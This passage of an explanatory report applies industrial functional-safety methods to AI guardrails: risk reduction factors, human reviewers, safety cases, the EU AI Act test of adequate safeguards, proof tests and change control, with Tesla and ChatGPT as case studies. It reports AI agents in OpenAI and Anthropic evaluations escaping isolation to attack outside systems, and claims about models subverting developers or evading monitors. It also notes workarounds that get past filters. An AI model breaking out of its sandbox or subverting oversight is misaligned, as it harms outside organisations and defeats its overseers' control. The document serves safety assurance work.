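Meeting all eight provisions does not justify claiming a factor of ten. HSE says they help show that the owner has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A filter can have complete documentation and still miss half of what it should catch, which the periodic tests would show.

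### Whether ten is the right limit for AI

The process industry applies the limit mainly to equipment that changes little and seldom has to act. If petrol reaches the top of a tank once in ten years, a switch that reduces spills by a factor of ten leaves one spill a century. The medicines check has to act 100 times a year, so the same factor leaves ten dangerous answers a year. That rate is about 0.001 an hour, roughly a hundred times the lowest failure rate that HSE lets owners claim for an ordinary control system. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a plant with such frequent demands would not normally rely on a factor of ten alone.

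Plant staff also notice when a safety function fails. At Runcorn, engineers do not formally test a low-integrity function that has to act more than twice a year, because a demand would reveal a fault sooner than a test. They also accept a successful operation in the past 12 months in place of a test, if the records show that the whole function worked, for example that the valve closed. Neither rule suits a guardrail, because its misses usually go unnoticed. A tank switch that stopped the pump yesterday will probably do so today, but one success is weaker evidence that a guardrail will work again, because a check that caught an adult's overdose may still miss a child's.

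A factor of ten is clearly too high for some guardrails. On unfamiliar prompts, the best guardrail in Young's study reduced harmful requests by a factor of only about 1.5. Attackers can reduce a better guardrail's factor to a similar level. In the earlier example of the medicines check, a true factor of ten would fall to 2.5 if 50 people copied a wording that always got past the check.

Unnoticed changes have a similar effect. A check that misses 2% of dangerous drafts reduces the number that get through by a factor of 50. If an update raises its miss rate to 60% and nobody notices for three months, the average over the year is 16.5%, a factor of about 6. If the owner notices within a week, the factor for the year is still about 32. Detecting a change quickly can therefore matter more than a few percentage points in the original test.

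There is also a reasonable case for allowing a factor of more than ten. A control system can receive a factor of ten without having been tried on hundreds of real demands. Verily's mental health filter missed only 9 of 900 crisis messages, so it seems odd to give it no more credit than an untested alarm. The limit compensates for missing evidence, so better evidence ought to raise it, as MOM allows for older equipment.

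But MOM requires that equipment to meet the whole standard, and a good score is only part of the evidence. Wood's sensor had a calculated factor of 500 but was still credited with ten at most. Verily's test messages were artificial and mostly stated the danger outright, so the filter's factor could be much lower in use than in the test.

For accidental demands, a sensible rule is to use the factor supported by the upper confidence bound on the miss rate in testing, capped at ten. The medicines check missed 15 of 299 drafts, which supports a factor of about 13, so the cap reduces it to ten. If the check had missed 60, the bound would have been about 24% and the factor about four. For deliberate demands, the owner should assume a factor of one unless red-teaming supports more, because one published workaround can remove the protection entirely.

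An assessor could go above ten if the test cases were real demands, the version was fixed, someone outside the project had judged the evidence, and the owner had a proven way of finding misses in service. This would depart from process-industry practice, and the departure should be stated in the safety argument.

### Credit for a human reviewer

Companies often put a person behind a guardrail and treat that person as the final protection. According to HSE, assessors typically assume that a plant operator who must act on an alarm in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action one time in ten. If the owner takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, a failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable, but no lower. Assessors normally assume that a person is about as reliable as an ordinary control system.

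The operator is only one part of the safety function. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the chain runs from the sensor, through the alarm and the operator's response, to the valve or switch the operator uses. OG46 applies if the owner claims a factor of up to ten for this chain, and IEC 61511 applies to any higher claim.

When a reviewer sees only the actions that a monitor flags, the safety function works only if both succeed. Suppose the monitor misses one harmful action in ten and the reviewer mishandles one alarm in ten. Both succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the function misses 19% of harmful actions, which reduces them by a factor of about 5. A factor of ten would require each to fail only about 5% of the time. The two could multiply to a factor of 100 only if the reviewer also examined actions that the monitor did not flag.

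HSE's figures also depend on conditions that few reviewers of AI outputs enjoy. For alarms on which safety depends, HSE cites industry guidance that sets these requirements:

- the alarm is independent of the control system, unless that system is itself designed for safety;
- the operator has training and a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same;
- the alarm stands out from others, has the highest priority and stays visible while it is active;
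- the owner states the operator's expected workload and performance, and verifies them.

An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands has no fixed response to follow, because each command needs a new judgement. The medicines pharmacist has a simpler task but, at the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, would see about 10,000 false alarms a year and at most 100 true ones. HSE recommends monitoring nuisance alarms and raising only alarms that deserve attention. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, an assessor should not assume that the pharmacist will handle nine true alarms in ten correctly.

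The owner can measure this instead by having a colleague mix known dangerous drafts in with the ordinary alarms, at about the usual rate, and count how many the pharmacist releases. If the pharmacist stops 29 out of 29, that supports a factor of ten for that part of the chain. The colleague would have to intercept any dangerous draft the pharmacist releases, and the pharmacist would have to know that these tests happen but not when.

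An automatic response can cover for a reviewer who is asleep or busy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the reviewer is absent, a false alert causes an unnecessary stop, but a real one does not go unanswered. The rule does not help if the reviewer wrongly dismisses a real alert, or if the AI system can do the damage in less than 30 minutes.

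### Writing the claim down

An assessor needs to see the reasons for a figure as well as the figure. A safety case gives both in what *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls a structured, defensible argument. Someone writing a safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. It also helps to record what would prove each claim wrong.

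The overall claim for the medicines assistant is that its own mistakes cause at most one dangerous answer a year to reach a patient. The evidence below is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes at most 100 dangerous drafts a year | A pharmacist read 10,000 drafts and found one | Several dangerous drafts in the next sample |
| The check misses at most one in ten of them | It missed 15 of 299 test drafts | A higher rate in a new test |
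| The check in service is the one the company tested | The version log and weekly comparisons of settings | A version that nobody approved |
| Another measure stops nine in ten of the remaining dangerous drafts | None yet | |

The weakest evidence is about how often the assistant writes dangerous drafts, rather than about the check. One dangerous draft in 10,000 suggests about 100 a year, but the 95% upper bound is about 470. To reduce this uncertainty, the pharmacist would have to read more drafts, because further tests of the check would not help.

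Deliberate misuse needs a separate case with different claims. The owner could claim, for example, that a skilled person needs at least 20 hours to find a wording that gets past the check, and that the company will block that wording within a day of it appearing online. Red-teaming would provide evidence for the first claim, and a rehearsal of the company's response would provide evidence for the second.

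Developers of the most capable models have started to move in this direction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that these developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

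OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the technical measures include cleaning the training data, attacking its own containment to find gaps, monitoring agents live and keeping tamper-proof records of what they do. These measures apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, so a business that builds a product on an OpenAI model cannot use them as the safety case for that product.

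*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the proposed review. Several senior managers would examine each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This pause requirement is weaker than the 30-minute rule, since someone could acknowledge an alert without acting on it.

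A veto gives a sceptical manager real power, but all the managers work for the company that wants the run to continue. OpenAI has since taken a step towards independent review. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on AI policy, reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims:

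- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

These claims concern models that work against their developers, but claims about users who misuse models could be written the same way. A single record of attempted subversion would disprove the third claim, unlike a claim that "our safeguards are robust", which no record could disprove. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Outside readers may therefore have to accept some conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

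By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and was using several layers of protection to depend less on any single one. It is too early to know how demanding its reviewers will be. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that the September proposals would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full, but might still not be enough.

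### The EU's test of adequate safeguards

Some AI systems are now legal in the EU only if their guardrails are good enough. Article 5 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, bars providers from marketing systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct any misuse that comes to light. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

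The European Union explains the test in recital 12 of the amending regulation. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material in each specific case. The provider must consider known and foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, limiting use, and setting up procedures for handling reports of abuse.

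The word "demonstrably" is the most useful part for an assessor, because a provider with a good filter but no test results would struggle to demonstrate anything. The tests also have to include people trying to defeat the filter, since the recital mentions circumvention. A filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be adequate a year later, because the state of the art advances. Comparing it with competing products on the same new test cases would give good evidence of whether it is still adequate.

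The regulation sets no acceptable miss probability. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts a sufficient reduction, so courts will have to decide how many failures are too many. A factor of ten would probably not satisfy them at a large service. If users made 10,000 attempts a day to create such images, a guardrail with that factor would let 1,000 through. A factor of 1,000 would still let ten through, and the provider's response to them would matter because the safeguards must also correct observed and reported misuse.

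OG46 allows an owner to keep a weak function that is well managed, provided the plant does not rely on it for a risk reduction factor of more than ten, but under Article 5 a filter that does not sufficiently reduce the prohibited output is inadequate even if it is well managed. What counts as a reasonable correction under the regulation depends on how the provider released the system, since a company that has published its model for anyone to download cannot correct every copy.

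### Finding the other factor of ten for the medicines assistant

If the medicines company credits its check with a tenfold reduction in dangerous answers, it still expects ten a year to reach patients, and its target is one. To meet the target, it can narrow the assistant's scope, check doses with conventional code or have pharmacists review the drafts. The figures below are invented and cover only the assistant's own mistakes.

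Narrowing the scope reduces the number of demands. Suppose 90 of the 100 dangerous drafts a year concern children or people with kidney disease. The company could have the assistant refer all such patients to a pharmacist. If the referral rule missed 5% of those cases, for example because a parent asked about a child from an adult's account, 4.5 of the 90 would remain. With the other ten, that makes 14.5 a year, of which the check would miss about 1.5. This result depends heavily on the dangerous drafts being concentrated in those groups. If the groups accounted for only 60 of the 100, the same rule would leave about 4 dangerous answers a year. The company would have to collect a few dozen dangerous drafts to estimate the groups' share.

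A dose table adds a different kind of check, in which ordinary code compares the assistant's separate dose fields with the approved list. Without qualification, the code can also be credited with reducing dangerous answers by a factor of at most ten. About 1.4 dangerous answers a year would then remain, as calculated earlier, because a wrong weight makes both checks miss one dangerous draft in 200. The code also checks only the dose fields, so if 15% of dangerous doses appeared elsewhere in the answer, it would miss at least those.

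Unlike the language model, conventional code has a route to qualification. If the company developed the code to IEC 61508 and showed that it missed only one dangerous dose in a hundred, about 0.5 dangerous answers a year would remain, nearly all of them caused by wrong weights. MOM advises plant owners against upgrading single components without considering the whole system. The same applies here, because better code would not correct the weights.

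Pharmacist review is the most flexible measure and the most expensive. Pharmacists would have to read the drafts that the check allowed, because the ten dangerous drafts it missed would be among them. If one answer in five contained a dose, they would have about 200,000 drafts to read a year. At three minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time pharmacists. Only one draft in 20,000 would be dangerous. HSE's figure of one failure in ten is for an operator responding to a clear alarm, and is not a safe assumption for a person searching for something so rare.

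| Added measure | Dangerous answers a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | The check keeps its factor of ten |
| Narrower scope | 1.5 | 90% of dangerous drafts concern the excluded patients |
| Dose table in unqualified code | 1.4 | Every dose is in the fields |
| Pharmacists read every draft with a dose | 1 if they miss 10%, 5 if they miss half | Pharmacists stay alert through 200,000 drafts |
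| Narrower scope and dose table | 0.2 | Both assumptions hold, and miss rates are the same for the remaining patients |

The dose table should come first because it is cheap to run and checks for the hazard directly. It does not quite meet the target by itself, so the company should also narrow the assistant's scope and have pharmacists answer dose questions for the patients it no longer serves. If those patients account for 20,000 dose questions a year, answering them at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. Pharmacists would also find it easier to stay attentive while answering questions than while searching for rare errors.

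The combination also allows for error in the weakest estimate in the assurance case, that the assistant writes 100 dangerous drafts a year. Even if it wrote 470, in the same proportions, slightly fewer than one a year would reach a patient.

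## Keeping the function working after release

The medicines company expects fewer than one dangerous answer a year from its narrower assistant, dose table and check. That forecast assumes the check still misses about 5% of dangerous drafts, as it did in the test of 299. But the test covered one version of the check and the questions patients were asking at the time. Ordinary events can raise the miss rate later, and most leave noticeable signs.

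| Event | Trace | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the check's model without notice | A new version in the call log, or a jump in the number of drafts flagged | The engineer who owns the check |
| Patients start asking different questions | A shift in ages, medicines or languages | The pharmacist who owns the hazard |
| Someone edits the instruction or the threshold | Live settings that differ from the approved ones | Someone who cannot make such edits |
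| The check times out and the answer goes through | More answers shown than verdicts recorded | Operations staff and the check's owner |
| Staff switch the check off because of false alarms | Hours in bypass, or no flags at all | The manager responsible for patient safety |

A silent update can show up in the daily number of flags. The check raises about 27 false alarms a day but at most two true ones a week, so the total mostly reflects false alarms. If the total drops from 27 to ten, something has changed, but the total doesn't show whether the new model is better at recognising safe drafts or worse at recognising dangerous ones. The version log is a more direct sign of an update and, as Yang found, often the only one.

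A change in traffic can weaken the protection even if nobody alters the check. Suppose a hospital starts recommending the assistant to patients who take ten or more medicines. Dangerous drafts rise from 100 to 300 a year, and the check misses 15% of the additional 200. It then lets 35 through each year instead of five, and its risk reduction factor falls from 20 to under nine. Server monitoring would show the increase in use but not the loss of protection.

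Developers often change a threshold in response to a reasonable complaint. For example, a doctor objects that the check keeps blocking a correct dose, and a developer raises the threshold that afternoon. The complaints stop, so the developer has no reason to look at whether the check now misses more wrong doses. Someone else should therefore regularly compare the live settings with the approved ones.

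Timeouts look like a performance problem, so operations staff may solve them by letting slow answers through. If 0.5% of a million answers a year timed out, 5,000 would go out unchecked. Slow drafts are probably the long ones, which cover several medicines and leave more room for error, so dangerous drafts may time out more often than others. At one dangerous draft in 10,000, there would be 100 a year. If a tenth of those timed out, ten a year would bypass the check, twice as many as it misses now. If they timed out only as often as other drafts, one would bypass it every two years. Comparing the number of answers sent with the number of verdicts would reveal the gap within a day.

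### Protections that trip too often

In the process industry, operators sometimes bypass a safety function because it keeps stopping the plant for no reason. *Functional Safety: Finding the right balance*, by two consultants at the safety company DEKRA (Vaudrey and de Salis, 2017), cites as a fairly typical example explosion suppressors that staff have disabled after spurious activations. The design itself makes some bypasses necessary. For instance, if a trip stops a pump at low pressure, operators have to override it at every start, because the pressure is low until the pump runs.

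Vaudrey and de Salis argue that risk falls as a plant adds safety functions, then rises again beyond some number. Spurious trips cause extra shutdowns and start-ups, when accidents are more common. Maintenance staff with too many functions to look after test some of them poorly or too rarely, so those functions reduce risk by less than specified. The two consultants write from experience and do not count bypasses, so their paper is good evidence that these problems occur but does not show how often.

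Even a short bypass is expensive. If the medicines check is off for 5% of the year, about 18 days, its miss probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.098

The factor falls from 20 to about 10, even though the check is just as accurate when it is on. Logging each bypass with a name and a reason, and ending it automatically, would limit the loss. The assistant should not give doses while the check is off. Staff also need a way to get false alarms fixed, because false alarms lead them to bypass the check and a ban on bypassing would not stop the alarms.

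People can also come to rely too much on a protection. Vaudrey and de Salis report that operators filling a tank often wait for the high-level trip to stop the flow, and that operators at the Buncefield fuel depot in England had got used to doing so before the explosion there. In the petrol tank example, if the switch were needed every week instead of once every two years, the tank would overflow whenever the switch stuck, about once in 25 years instead of once a century. The same can happen with a guardrail if the developers stop correcting the assistant's mistakes because the guardrail usually catches them.

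### A monthly proof test for the medicines check

The medicines company can proof-test its check by inserting draft answers known to be dangerous into the live system, much as a technician tests the tank switch by lifting its float. Each month, pharmacists write 60 such drafts based on patients' recent questions. The drafts go through the same servers, settings and blocking code as real ones. If the check fails to block a test draft, software discards it at the last step before the screen, so no patient sees it. Nothing in the check's input may distinguish test drafts from real ones.

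If the check misses each draft independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* misses in 60 is

C(60, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drafts from 60. Adding this up from *k* = 7 to 60 gives the chance of an alarm when the company sets the limit at seven misses.

| True miss rate | Average misses in 60 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
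| 5% | 3 | 3% |
| 10% | 6 | 39% |
| 20% | 12 | 97% |

At the original miss rate of 5%, the company would get a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate rose to 20%, the next test would almost certainly detect it. A rise to 10% is harder to detect, but it matters because any rate above 10% would no longer support the factor of ten that the company claims. Adding up three months' results makes this smaller rise easier to detect. With a limit of 16 misses in 180 drafts, the chance of detecting a 10% miss rate is about 73%, and the chance of a false alarm is about 2%.

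As with the tank switch, a sudden fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average. With a monthly test, the assistant writes about four dangerous drafts in that half month, and at a miss rate of 20%, about one gets past the check. With a yearly test, ten of the 50 dangerous drafts written in half a year would get past it.

The company should decide in advance what it will do after an alarm. It could stop the assistant from giving doses, pass dose questions to pharmacists and run a second test on 60 new drafts the same day. An unchanged check would raise an alarm in both tests only about once in 1,100 pairs of tests. But one good result in the second test isn't enough to dismiss the alarm, because a check with a 10% miss rate would pass that test 61% of the time. Someone should also review the version log and the settings, and read the missed drafts for anything they have in common.

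The drafts should be new each month so that developers cannot gradually fit the check to them. Rerunning the old drafts separately is still useful, because if the check caught a draft in March and missed it in April, that is direct evidence of a change.

This test covers the kinds of accidental mistakes that pharmacists expect. The company still has to repeat the red-teaming and the trial with the check slowed down and switched off.

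### Changes that void earlier evidence

Under OG46, owners should review and control changes. Applying this to a guardrail means deciding which tests each change makes out of date. One possible scheme for the medicines check follows.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the check, including a minor version | Miss rate, false-alarm rate and overlap with the dose table | 299 dangerous drafts, a large sample of safe ones, and both checks together |
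| New instruction or threshold | Miss rate and false-alarm rate | The same drafts |
| New model in the assistant | Number of dangerous drafts, and the miss rate on that model's mistakes | A fresh sample of the assistant's drafts, with any dangerous ones added to the tests |
| New patient group, language or medicine | Results outside the tested conditions of use | Drafts for the new group, reported separately |
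| Updated dose list | Results for the medicines whose limits changed | A second pharmacist's calculation and several drafts on each side of every new limit |
| New timeout, server or blocking code | Evidence that the whole chain acts in time | Known dangerous drafts through the live chain, with the check slowed down and switched off |
| New colour on the screen | None, if the change cannot affect the answer or the time taken | None, but someone records why |

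Developers are most likely to overlook a new model in the assistant, because the check itself stays the same.

Small changes can add up. If five edits to the threshold each raise the miss rate by one percentage point, a 5% miss rate becomes 10%, though each increase looks harmless on its own. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with both the previous one and the one that passed the full test.

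Urgent changes need a faster procedure. When someone publishes a wording that gets past the check, waiting two weeks for a review would leave patients at risk. The company could run the existing test drafts automatically, release the correction within hours and complete the remaining tests afterwards. It should keep the previous version ready to restore, because a rule written in a hurry might block every mention of a common medicine.

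### Tesla's driver monitoring

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering. The driver has to supervise it constantly, so the car monitors the driver's attention and gives a warning when it lapses. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the car hit something in its path in 211 of these crashes, and 14 people died in those 211.

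In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, but that did not mean they were watching the road. The monitoring had apparently worked as Tesla designed it, so a proof test against those criteria would have found no fault.

Tesla filed a recall of about two million vehicles on 12 December 2023. The recall's software update made warnings larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made attention requirements stricter near traffic lights and signs off the highway. It also made Autopilot simpler to switch on, and suspended it for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

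On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars and worrying results from the agency's own preliminary tests. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla in May, lists twenty crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal. When testers covered the cabin camera, they could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

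The letter also describes problems with change control. Tesla had altered the sensitivity and sampling window of the extra monitoring after releasing it, and NHTSA wanted to know why. The simpler activation was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while driving. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes. If crashes fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

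By January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the regulator's list, still showed the inquiry as open in April 2026, two years after it began. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

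Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped including basic Autopilot on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026. Buyers who want automatic steering now have to subscribe to a more capable system. Evidence about how the monitoring works with Autopilot would not automatically apply to that system, because drivers may trust the new system more and watch the road less.

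### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short conversations than in long ones. The model might correctly suggest a suicide helpline when a user first mentioned wanting to die, but give a harmful answer after many more messages. OpenAI said this happened because parts of the model's safety training became less effective as the conversation grew. It also said that its classifiers sometimes rated content as less serious than it was and failed to block it when they should have, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

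The assumed protection was the model's own training, backed up by classifiers. OpenAI had tested both, but good results in short exchanges could not show how they would perform after a hundred messages. Conversation length would belong among the conditions of use in a specification. The medicines company could handle the same risk by placing some of its 60 test drafts late in long conversations, or by giving the check only the latest question and the patient's details.

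OpenAI then announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, and it introduced parental controls in September. In October, the company reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had updated the model with help from more than 170 clinicians, and that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. If every unreliable answer counts as a miss, that supports a factor of about 20, but the figure comes from OpenAI's own tests.

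The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. This change may outlast the improvement to any one model, because each new model will have to pass those tests.

### Test environments that were not closed

Developers test how well AI agents can hack by giving them practice targets in an environment that is supposed to be cut off from real systems. In 2026, this isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

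From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Any check of the isolation before the evaluation had therefore missed the weakness, and monitoring did not lead OpenAI to its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

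OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run again reached an outside system. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It introduced safety cases that autumn. The September incident is a good reason to test the isolation of every environment separately, though it does not prove that the earlier corrections failed, since the two environments may have differed.

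Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had misconfigured these evaluations, some of which dated back to April. Here, too, the protection was an assumption, in this case that the tests could not reach real targets. Any check made before the first runs did not reveal the error, which went unreported for up to three months. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

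Isolation is easier to proof-test than a text filter. Before each run, a short script inside the environment can try to contact a company-owned server outside it. If the server receives anything, the run does not start. An engineer who didn't build the environment should repeat this test after every change to the network settings. The script tests only the connections it tries, so the company also needs a log of traffic at the edge of the network and someone to read it during the run.

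### Incident counts without a count of demands

These cases reveal failure modes that the developers' tests did not cover or did not lead them to correct. A single well-documented incident is enough for other developers to test for the same failure, so they can now test for inattentive drivers who still meet the criteria, safeguards that weaken in long conversations, and isolation that nobody has checked from the inside.

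An incident count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the protection worked when it was needed. For example, 700 of the 1,200 agents in the evaluation attacked Hugging Face, but this doesn't mean that isolation fails 58% of the time. The agents relied on the same isolation, so this was closer to one failure than to 700. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing in how many comparable runs agents tested the isolation without getting out.

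Incident counts are also often incomplete. Tesla mostly learns of crashes through its cars' data connection when an airbag or similar device has deployed, and NHTSA calculates that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The regulator therefore considers the true crash rate with Autopilot uncertain. A guardrail's misses are even less likely to be discovered.

The timing of incidents can give some indication of whether a fix worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a similar inquiry into Waymo, whose driverless cars had passed stopped school buses. Waymo had finished updating the software a year earlier, yet most of the reported incidents came after the update. The update clearly did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it if the cars met many more school buses afterwards or if people became more likely to report incidents.

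NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing denominators, including weekly mileage with and without the recall update and the number of warnings drivers received. Mileage would show whether crashes had become rarer per mile. It would not give the probability that the monitoring misses a lapse in attention, which has to be calculated per lapse rather than per mile. The warnings count only the lapses that the car detected. To find the rest, someone would have to watch recordings of a random sample of drives and note each time the driver looked away, whether or not the car reacted.
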